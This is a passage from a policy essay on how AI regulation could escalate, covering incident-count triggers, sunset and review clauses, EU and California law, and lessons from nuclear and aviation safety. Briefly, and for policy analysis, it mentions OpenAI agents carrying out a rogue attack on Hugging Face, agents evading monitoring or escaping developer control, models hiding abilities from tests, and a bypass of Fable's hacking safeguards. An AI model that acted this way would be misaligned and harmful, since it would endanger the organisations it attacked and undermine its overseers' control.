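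| Automatic at 6 reports | 21% | 81% |
| Act-or-explain at 6 reports, careful regulator | 4% | 73% |
| Act-or-explain at 6 reports, captured regulator | 1% | 32% |

Act-or-explain is clearly better than the automatic rule at 8 reports if the regulator is careful, but much worse at catching real danger if the regulator is captured. The two perform equally well when the regulator cancels about a third of real alarms.

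A law can make it harder for regulators to avoid a step with a poor excuse. It can set a short deadline, after which the step takes effect if the regulator has published nothing. It can also require an independent panel to approve a second refusal in a row. Without such limits, officials could publish the same vague explanation every year. An automatic rule seems best for light steps, since a false alarm does little damage and debating the step might take more effort than carrying it out. Act-or-explain suits more burdensome steps, and emergencies need discretion because nobody can list every possible danger in advance.

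### Why relaxing needs a different threshold

If the rules tighten and relax at the same number of reports, they may switch back and forth by chance. Suppose the harm rate has doubled, so the regulator expects 8 reports a year, and stricter rules apply whenever there are at least 8 in a year. Even if the danger stays the same, there is a 45% chance that the next year will bring 7 or fewer reports and the rules will lapse. Companies would have to build testing teams, dismiss them and hire them again.

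A lower threshold over a longer period is more reliable. If the rules relax only after two years with no more than 10 reports in total, the chance of relaxing them while the harm rate is still doubled falls to 8%. If the rate has returned to normal, the chance is 82%. These figures assume that the stricter rules do not affect the number of incidents.

If the rules do work, a low count is harder to interpret, because a regulator that receives four reports in a year with mandatory testing can't conclude that there would be only four without it. Companies may also report less once reports have led to stricter rules. The regulator should therefore ask whether companies have fixed the cause, as the NRC does, and relax the rules one step at a time to see whether incidents increase again.

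A cautious approach risks leaving stricter rules in place indefinitely, even when the original alarm was false. A law should let the rules loosen quickly in that case. If an audit finds that the extra reports came from better reporting, there is no fault to fix, so there is no reason to wait two years before loosening the rules.

### How AI law escalates now

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate draft from September, none would override stronger state laws.

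| Bill | Main sponsors | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

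As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills' main powers depend on evaluating models, so the government could block a model that had never caused an incident. This is an advantage over an incident trigger when a danger is too severe to wait for. The MONITOR Act would apply nearly the strictest rules to every advanced model from the start, so a trigger would add little. Incident data would be more useful under the FRONTIER Act, which could, for example, require the regulator to evaluate a model again if its agents caused more than a set number of incidents after release.

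For now, federal escalation depends mostly on the White House. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Making such a demand is much faster than passing a law, but a later administration could drop it just as quickly.

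Skladany's proposal for adaptive laws comes closest to a general system of built-in triggers. Such a law would add unemployment benefits if job losses from AI mounted, and introduce different policies, such as better sick leave, if employment grew. Skladany argues that this would give companies more certainty, since they could see in advance how the rules would change, while legislators could still amend the law. Besides triggers, which change the rules at a set point, he recommends sliding scales, which tighten restrictions gradually as harm increases.

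For serious AI incidents, a few well-separated steps would give companies a more stable target than a sliding scale. If the number of required safety tests rose in proportion to the yearly incident count in the running example, the requirement could triple from one year to the next by chance. Sliding scales work well for something like unemployment, where governments have frequent and fairly precise data, but they would be a poor fit here.

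### A sample ladder

In this ladder for the running example, only the first step depends on the number of reports. The later steps depend on what the regulator learns from the earlier ones. Reserving the highest steps for very high counts would be a mistake, because even if the harm rate had doubled, 12 or more reports would arrive in only 11% of years.

| Step | What sets it off | What changes | Who decides | How it ends |
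|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | Always in force | Companies report incidents, near misses and hours of use, and the regulator audits a random sample of them | – | – |
| 1. Data demand | 6 serious-incident reports or 60 near-miss reports in a year | Companies hand over logs, and the regulator audits how fully they report | Automatic | After six months, unless step 2 has begun |
| 2. Inspection | At least a 50% probability that the harm rate has doubled, or one very severe incident | Inspectors examine companies, and outsiders test their agents | Regulator must act or explain within 30 days | Inspectors find no fault, or companies fix it |
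| 3. Approval before release | At least an 80% probability, or a confirmed serious fault that several companies share | New agents for the affected kind of work need approval | Regulator must act or explain within 60 days, and an independent panel must approve any refusal | Companies fix the fault, and two years bring no more than 10 reports |
| 4. Suspension | Imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no effective fix | Companies stop the affected use | Regulator acts at once, with independent review within 14 days | Companies demonstrate a fix |

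Requiring approval delays useful products, so step 3 has an 80% cutoff. Under the earlier formula, that cutoff counts a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed rise. The threshold for serious-incident reports has to grow with use. At 200 million hours a year, it would be 11 instead of 6, which keeps the chance of a false alarm close to 20%.

Suppose the sixth report of the year arrives in September. Companies hand over their logs, and by the end of December there have been 8 reports. With the earlier prior probabilities for an uncertain reporting rate, the probability that the harm rate has doubled is only 38%, because companies may be reporting more. The audit then finds that they still report about one near miss in ten, which makes that explanation unlikely. The probability rises to about 54%, which is enough for step 2.

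Inspectors next discover that several companies' agents can be tricked into approving payments. If such a finding is four times as likely when the harm rate has doubled as when it hasn't, the odds of a doubling rise from 1.17 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, a probability of 82%. The regulator must now require approval for new payment agents or explain why it won't. Agents that do other work stay under the lighter rules. If the inspectors had found the weakness at only one company, the regulator would have ordered that company to fix it and kept the same rules for the others.

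## Sunset and review clauses

An incident trigger does nothing until enough reports arrive. If the harm is rare or companies report little of it, a government can keep its light rules for years without deciding whether they are still right. A sunset or review date in the law requires the government to make that decision, whatever the reports show.

### What happens on the date

A review clause requires somebody to examine a rule by a set date but leaves the rule in force. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless lawmakers renew it. A law can also include stricter rules that take effect when its light rules expire, unless lawmakers extend the light rules. Ranchordás, in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, uses the term "sunrise clause" for a provision that takes effect only when certain conditions hold. Some American states have combined sunrise and sunset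 clauses, so that a new regime starts when a temporary one ends.

| Clause in a light-touch law | What happens on the date | Who has to act | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Whoever wants stricter rules | Light rules continue |
| Review clause | An official or agency examines the rules | The reviewer, then whoever wants stricter rules | Light rules continue |
| Sunset clause | The law lapses | Whoever wants to keep the light rules | No rules, and no duty to report incidents |
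| Expiring light regime | Stricter rules begin | Whoever wants to keep the light rules | Stricter rules apply |

An ordinary sunset clause suits strict rules that a legislature adopted in a hurry after a shocking incident. It would be a mistake in a light-touch law, because the reporting duty would lapse with the rest of the law and the regulator would lose its main source of evidence.

### Why the default matters

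*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if lawmakers do nothing, but that this matters a great deal because laws are so hard to pass. The idea is at least as old as the US Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make Congress reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public at each vote. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry pointed out that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a law's repeal.

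Gerry's point applies to light AI rules too. Suppose we rate strictness from 0 to 10 and the light rules are at 3. The House prefers 2, the Senate 5 and the president 6. Each accepts whichever option is closer to its preference, and a new law needs approval from all three. If the light rules are permanent, the House can block every attempt to tighten them.

If rules at 8 instead take effect when the light rules expire, the president can block a simple extension, because 8 is closer to 6 than 3 is. The House then has a reason to offer a compromise at, say, 5, which all three prefer to 8. But if the fallback is 10, the president is better off accepting the extension, since 10 is further from 6 than 3 is. The harsher fallback therefore leaves the light rules in place, unless the president can convince the House that he or she will veto the extension anyway.

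*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches the same general conclusion by modeling the renewal process. Whether lawmakers renew a temporary policy depends on the permanent policy that would otherwise apply and whether certain key lawmakers can accept it. A legislature that wants an AI deadline to have some effect should therefore choose a fallback it could accept, such as outside testing before release, and avoid one that everybody knows it would never allow, such as a ban.

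### How a deadline can produce better data

Four reports a year are weak evidence of either danger or safety. Under an incident trigger, the light rules stay in place while the evidence is this uncertain, but if the light rules are set to expire, stricter ones replace them, which gives companies a reason to supply better evidence.

Suppose lawmakers will extend the light rules only if companies show with 95% confidence that AI agents cause fewer than 0.8 serious incidents per million hours, twice the original rate. Auditors search a random sample of 5 million hours of logs and find 2 incidents. The observed rate is 0.4 per million hours, but the 95% upper limit is about 6.3 incidents, or 1.26 per million hours, so the light rules would end. If the auditors instead search 25 million hours and find 10 incidents, the upper limit is about 17 incidents, or 0.68 per million hours, so lawmakers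 would extend the rules. The observed rate is the same in both audits, but the larger one measures it precisely enough to show that the agents meet the standard.

The European Union does something similar with medicines. A drug that meets a serious unmet need can get conditional approval before the company has all the data that regulators normally require. The approval lasts one year. To renew it, the company has to report its progress on specific obligations, such as completing a clinical trial, and regulators reassess whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Once the data are complete, the drug can move to ordinary approval.

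A yearly renewal for AI agents could work the same way, with audits and usage data in place of trials. But regulators may hesitate to withdraw an AI system that thousands of businesses use every day, just as they may hesitate to withdraw a drug over a late trial when patients have few alternatives. The fallback should therefore include a moderate response to missing data, such as a freeze on new uses, as well as full withdrawal.

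Two other approaches combine a set date with a plan to gather evidence. Ranchordás recommends experimental rules, which apply to a limited group for a fixed period and end with an evaluation, so regulators can compare that group with everyone else. Ranchordás thinks officials who depart from the results should have a stronger duty than usual to explain why. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programs that commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

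American air pollution policy is a good example of scheduled review. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years, and later funded a ten-year research program to inform upcoming reviews of the fine particle standards. The early standard covered all suspended particles. When studies showed that smaller particles did the most harm, the agency changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometers, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. A trigger with a fixed threshold could not have made that change, because it would still have been based on the total amount of suspended particles. An AI law needs scheduled reviews partly because its first definition of an incident will probably be wrong in some way.

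### Objections to deadlines

Lawmakers may renew a rule out of habit. Many American states adopted sunset clauses in the 1970s and 1980s to get rid of obsolete programs and agencies, but Ranchordás reports that legislatures repeatedly renewed most of them. Quandt is more positive in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finding that state sunset laws work best when lawmakers might really let something lapse and must actively choose to renew it, and that deadlines for whole agencies had the most consistent benefits. However, these are economic associations and provide little evidence about whether anyone became safer.

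Deadlines also attract lobbyists. Gersen notes that temporary laws affect both how interest groups lobby for favors and how legislators extract favors from them. An AI company facing expensive testing would have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying before each deadline, while the people its agents might harm are scattered and mostly don't know they are at risk. Hamilton's argument partly answers this concern, because a deadline also gives critics an occasion to organize. But critics have to win at every deadline, and a single long extension can undo several years of work.

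The third drawback is that sunset clauses can discourage investment. American tax credits for wind power came up for renewal every three years, while a wind farm took three to seven years to develop, so a company could start building without knowing whether the credit would still exist when it finished. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás blames this mismatch for slowing long-term investment. The problem may be smaller for AI models, which companies replace every few months, than for the data centers that run them. Publishing the stricter rules in advance would help companies plan for operating with or without them. Ranchordás adds that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society and provide certainty in the long run.

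Kysar (2011) makes the more basic objection in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that this argument is compelling for tax law but that Kysar applies it too broadly. For AI, Kysar's objection seems right about a sunset clause that only sets a deadline. If the law doesn't also require audits or usage data, lawmakers will know little more when it expires than when they passed it.

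### Whether reviews happen and change anything

McCray and colleagues looked for American programs that actually revisit their rules. They collected 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and checked whether each had happened and had involved substantive changes. More than half failed this test. Six of the failures were official promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any had been kept.

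Only 5 of the 32 initiatives counted as planned adaptation. Some of the others changed rules without gathering new evidence, and some gathered evidence without changing rules. For instance, the highway safety agency published studies on the effects of its past rules, but staff didn't know of any case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

The survey is old, and its cases came from an earlier report and from asking around, so 5 in 32 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate. Some unconfirmed reviews may also have happened without leaving a public record. But ordinary review clauses may well do worse, because these were initiatives that somebody had thought worth mentioning.

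Even the air quality reviews ran late, and several began only after opponents sued and courts ordered the EPA to proceed. But the agency completed reviews for all six main pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The deadline was useful largely because outsiders could enforce it. Courts can also object to renewals made without a proper review. In 1975, a federal appeals court sent a case back to the Federal Power Commission, which had repeatedly extended an experimental natural gas program without properly evaluating the results.

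Regular reviews also depend on funding. Expert panels used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, but they lost their core funding in 1995 and now wait until enough sponsors come forward. All five successful programs also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. An AI law could give the assessment to an independent panel with its own budget.

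Legislatures can let a law lapse with as little thought as they renew one. Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date. Gersen recounts that Congress extended them for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006, after an intense debate. Several powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House of Representatives left at the start of the pandemic without voting on an extension. A ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. Strict AI rules could take effect by a similar accident when a light regime expires, which is another reason to choose a fallback that would do limited damage.

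### Reviews in the EU AI Act

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) compares eight EU laws on digital technology and finds that nearly all require reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the AI Act and a law on semiconductors define detailed indicators for those reviews. In all eight, only the European Commission can formally start a revision, though under the AI Act a board of national representatives can recommend one.

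As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The Commission must review other parts, including transparency and enforcement, every four years. The evidence for the four-year reviews includes the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the state of technical standards and the number of small companies entering the market. When considering amendments, the Commission must also take account of new technology and of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk.

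Four years is a long time to wait between reviews. If AI use doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in that time. The yearly reviews are more useful, but the lists stay the same if the Commission decides to change nothing or finishes late.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses without a new law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. A new use must be at least as risky as those already on the list, and the Commission must consider 11 criteria. One is the harm a use has already caused, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. Incident reports therefore count as evidence for stricter rules, but the Commission doesn't have to act, however many there are.

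The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list, such as education, employment and law enforcement. If reports showed that companion chatbots were damaging users' mental health, this power would probably not be enough, and the EU would need a new law. Schrepel describes a bigger example. The first draft of the AI Act classified systems by purpose, which made little sense once ChatGPT appeared and could serve almost any purpose. Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which was easy only because the Act had not yet passed.

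Article 6(7) comes closer to an escalation trigger. Some systems in the eight areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission must remove one of these exemptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that keeping it would weaken protection of people's health, safety or rights. The article sets no numerical threshold or deadline, and the Commission judges the evidence itself. The European Parliament or a member country could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but the exemption would remain until the Commission removed it.

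Both articles are in a part of the Act that now starts to apply to the listed uses in December 2027. The change of date is the best available test of an expiring light regime for AI. The rules for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and if lawmakers had done nothing, stricter rules would have replaced lighter ones. Instead, they passed the amending law. Cuatrecasas reports that it was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the deadline.

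The date did force a decision, but the delay had little to do with evidence about harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected. A legislature that plans to let light rules expire should therefore have the standards, inspectors and forms for the stricter rules ready well before the date. Otherwise, the lack of preparation becomes the reason for an extension, and companies or officials who want to keep the light rules have an incentive to prepare slowly.

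The same law also made one part of the Act stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, certain AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The law's introduction mentions the yearly duty to review the banned practices, but it gives the spread of these systems as the reason for the change. The public outcry over Grok's images came while lawmakers were already revising the Act. That timing probably mattered more than the review clause, though the clause may have made the ban easier to justify.

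### Reviews in California's SB 53

SB 53 requires three yearly reports, starting on or before 1 January 2027. The law, available from the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the other two. The attorney general must summarize reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology must use recent evidence to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

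| Review | Evidence it must use | If nobody acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk and banned lists, yearly | New technology and risks to health, safety and rights | Lists stay the same |
| EU transparency and enforcement, every four years | National resources, penalties, standards and market entry | Rules stay the same |
| California incident summary, yearly | Incident reports that the state has reviewed | Nothing changes |
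| California whistleblower summary, yearly | Reports from developers' staff | Nothing changes |
| California definitions, yearly | Recent evidence and developments | Definitions stay the same |

An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Each change removed a way for the rules to get stricter without another vote.

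The incident summary is likely to be thin. It covers only events that meet SB 53's narrow definition, omits anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and doesn't have to include data on how much people used the models. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring that data and an estimate of underreporting, and by committing to a public hearing and a vote on each year's findings.

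SB 53 does contain one review with a firm consequence, on a narrower point. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. If that stops being true, the office must withdraw its permission. The legislature was evidently willing to bind an agency when the condition compared two sets of rules. A condition based on harm would be harder to write, but it could take the same form.

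### Combining a date with an incident trigger

Suppose a law requires a decision on outside testing two years after the last review, or once there have been 8 serious-incident reports in a calendar year, whichever comes first. The regulator checks the count at the end of each year. The table shows the average time to a decision if the situation in the first column began just after a review.

| Situation | Trigger only | Date only | Whichever comes first |
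|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate doubled | 22 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| Harm rate doubled, reporting probability halved | 20 years | 24 months | 23 months |
| Companies stop reporting | Never | 24 months | 24 months |

The trigger saves several months when reporting is steady. The scheduled review date makes the biggest difference when reporting gets worse and the trigger is close to useless. The date also weakens the incentive to hide incidents, because a company that conceals the eighth report can delay the decision only until the next review.

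Either event should lead to the same procedure. An independent panel would examine audits, usage data and near misses, and publish its findings within, say, 90 days. Legislators would then have another 90 days to vote to extend the light rules, and if they didn't, outside testing would become mandatory. If the legislature prefers to leave the choice to the regulator, an act-or-explain rule could replace the vote. In either case, the duties to report incidents and usage should not expire.

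The panel must be ready before an incident occurs. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it keeps teams that can leave for a crash site at short notice. McCray and colleagues count it as planned adaptation even though accidents, rather than scheduled dates, trigger its work. The board is independent of the aviation regulator, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transportation.

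An early decision shouldn't postpone the next scheduled one. Suppose 8 reports arrive by chance in the first year, and a hurried investigation finds nothing wrong. If that restarted the two-year review period, a false alarm would give companies an extra year under the light rules. The full review should keep its original date, when the panel has had time to complete a large audit.

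## Whether incidents can warn of a catastrophe in time

A law that combines review dates with an incident trigger still relies on small incidents to warn of large ones. For a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, stricter rules are of little use unless they arrive first. The argument that incidents can provide enough warning has four premises:

1. Smaller events with the same causes come before a catastrophe.
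2. Somebody notices and reports them.
3. The people in charge understand them as warnings.
4. Stricter rules take effect before the catastrophe.

The warning works only if all four conditions hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the warning would work about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle. If the ratio were fixed, a regulator could estimate the risk of a disaster by counting near misses, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

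The ratio of minor to major incidents varies too much for minor incidents to reliably predict a catastrophe. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the ratio differed markedly in emergency department visits and medication errors, and changed systematically in British road accidents. It concluded that preventing minor incidents will not necessarily reduce major ones in proportion.

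Small accidents could still predict large ones even if the ratio between them is not fixed. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether injuries at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next. One measure of injuries was the number of working days miners missed or spent on restricted duty because of them.

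| Days lost or restricted in a year | Odds of a death the next year, relative to a mine with none | Same, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Much of the apparent link between injuries and deaths came from exposure, because large mines have more of both. After adjustment for exposure, lost days still predicted deaths when there were many of them, but not when there were only a few. Permanently disabling injuries also remained a warning sign after adjustment for hours and other incidents, and each one was associated with 37% higher odds of a death.

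Some critics reject even this weaker link. In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott argues that minor and major accidents share few causes, if any, and that work on minor ones distracts from the greatest dangers. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant James Howe points out that some companies with award-winning injury rates had some of the worst disasters. The mining results suggest that Marriott overstates the case, but Howe's examples are a good reason not to treat a low incident count as proof of safety.

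Whether small AI incidents warn of a catastrophe depends on the type of failure. An agent that pays the wrong supplier has probably made a simple mistake, and such mistakes should become rarer as models improve. But better models may also be able to do more damage, so incidents could become rarer while the danger of a catastrophe rises. An agent that evades its monitoring is a more relevant warning, because the same behavior could lead to a much larger loss of control. Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon might cause no smaller incidents beforehand.

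### Measuring how close an event came

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a precursor program to estimate how close events at nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor core. Under the method described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts screen the reports that plants submit and discard about 85% of them. For the rest, they enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event usually counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

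In February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost its outside power. A faulty breaker then kept one backup generator from supplying power for almost two and a half hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose the other generator had a 4% chance of failing, and operators would then have had a 5% chance of not restoring power in time:

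$$P(\text{core damage}) = 1 \times 1 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.002$$

The power loss and the first generator's failure each get a probability of 1 because they had already happened. If both generators had been available, and each had a 4% chance of failing independently, the result would have been 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.00008, which is 25 times lower.

The method also works for faults that cause no accident. Suppose a generator is broken for 90 days at a plant that loses outside power once in 50 years on average. The fault adds

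$$\frac{90}{365} \times 0.02 \times (0.002 - 0.00008) \approx 0.0000095$$

to the probability of core damage, or about 1 in 100,000. That makes it a precursor, although the plant never needed the generator.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger.

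An AI regulator would struggle to copy the calculation, because engineers know much more about how often generators fail than anyone knows about how often AI safeguards do. Suppose an agent escaped, and three remaining safeguards would all have to fail before it caused a catastrophe. If each had a 1% to 20% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe would be anywhere from 1 in a million to 8 in 1,000, so the event could be barely a precursor or a very serious one. The regulator could still list the safeguards that remained after each incident and investigate whenever only one was left.

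### Warnings that nobody acted on

Underreporting matters less when a disaster has many precursors. If companies report one in ten precursors, the chance of at least one report is 41% with 5 precursors, 65% with 10 and 95% with 29. These figures assume that companies report each precursor independently, but a company that wants to hide a problem may hide all of them. Still, audits and whistleblower protection can improve the odds considerably, so a law can strengthen the second premise.

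A report is useful only if somebody understands it and acts on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, long before the hole in the plant's reactor lid. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) is an account by the shift supervisor on duty, and its introduction describes the start of the event as almost identical to that of the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. Thirteen months before that accident, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors correctly warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company did not act. The NRC's precursor program later estimated that the 1977 event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

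### The Boeing 737 MAX

In late October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and finished a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

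The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes that analysis. Even with the directive, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The crashes were 133 days apart, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*.

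The FAA said it had used the analysis to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). A rough calculation shows why the agency may have thought it could wait. The analysis estimated 15 crashes in 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 planes, or about one per 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. The actual fleet was much smaller, and at that rate 400 planes would have had about a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months before the expected fix.

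That 2% depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If 10 pilots in 100 would have failed instead of 1, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%.

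The first crash was also evidence that the estimate was too low. About 240 planes were in service by then, and regulators had certified the model less than two years earlier, so the fleet had accumulated at most 480 years of flying. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was only about 5%. The directive might have made later flights safer, but the agency had little evidence of how much.

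The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance considered only single estimates of risk, not the full range of uncertainty. It also found no documented process for independently reviewing the analyses or the decisions based on them. If the range of plausible risks crosses a safety limit, the National Academies suggest collecting more data or relying more on other protections, such as safety margins and backups.

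The FAA partly understood the warning, since it had already decided that the software needed a permanent change. But in February 2019, its head of aviation safety described the first crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes. The agency had the power to ground the fleet before the second crash without a new rule, but it did so only afterward.

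### How people read the incidents of 2026

Many researchers treated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, described it as a wake-up call about loss of control (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge thought the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but it added to the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

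Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson. He argued that defenders need unrestricted open models, because the safeguards on closed models had blocked legitimate security work during the attack. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities, and said they would then have to help defend the organizations that could no longer use them. People who agree that an incident is a warning may still disagree about which rule should follow.

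The fourth premise is the weakest for AI at present because the legal response has been slow. Congress has passed none of the three major bills before it, and the White House has relied on voluntary guidance and its own demands of developers. The breach was a smaller event with a plausible link to a catastrophe, the public learned about it within days, and experts quickly recognized it as a warning, yet no federal law had followed by early December. An escalation trigger could shorten that delay, but it can't help with a catastrophe that has no precursors, so the first premise remains a more fundamental limit.

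### Triggers that do not wait for harm

A capability trigger, such as those in AI companies' safety policies, responds to what a model can do. Developers often call promises to act on such triggers "if-then commitments". Tests can reveal the danger before anyone gets hurt, if they are good enough and the model doesn't hide its abilities.

The Hugging Face breach tested one such promise. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that OpenAI has a policy of halting further development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model seemed to qualify. Tyler Johnson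 of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but noted that another part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the threshold, but it promised a technical report after a review.

OpenAI's promise has an indicator, a threshold and a consequence, but the company decides for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold. A law could give that decision to an independent evaluator and set a deadline for making it. Governments can also act quickly on evidence of capability. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The administration lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop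 a scale for grading such weaknesses.

Compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws, let a law require safeguards in advance, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But they can miss dangerous models as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model with the same ability as one that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later and fall below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend a way to update the number and to replace the measure itself.

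For some events, one occurrence should be enough. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The disease no longer occurs naturally, so no background rate could explain a case. An AI law could do the same for the events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from its developer's control.

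Waiting for several escapes before tightening the rules could be very dangerous. Suppose each escape has an independent 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. After eight escapes, the chance that at least one has become a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A rule triggered by the first escape still leaves a 10% chance that the first escape becomes a catastrophe, so it works best alongside capability tests.

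| Trigger | What it can catch before serious harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Dangers with many smaller precursors | Needs time and reports |
| Capability test | Dangerous abilities before release | Tests can miss abilities, and companies can dispute results |
| Compute threshold | Large models before training | Measures size instead of danger |
| First occurrence | Rare events with no innocent explanation | The first event may be the catastrophe |

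### How much evidence to demand before regulating

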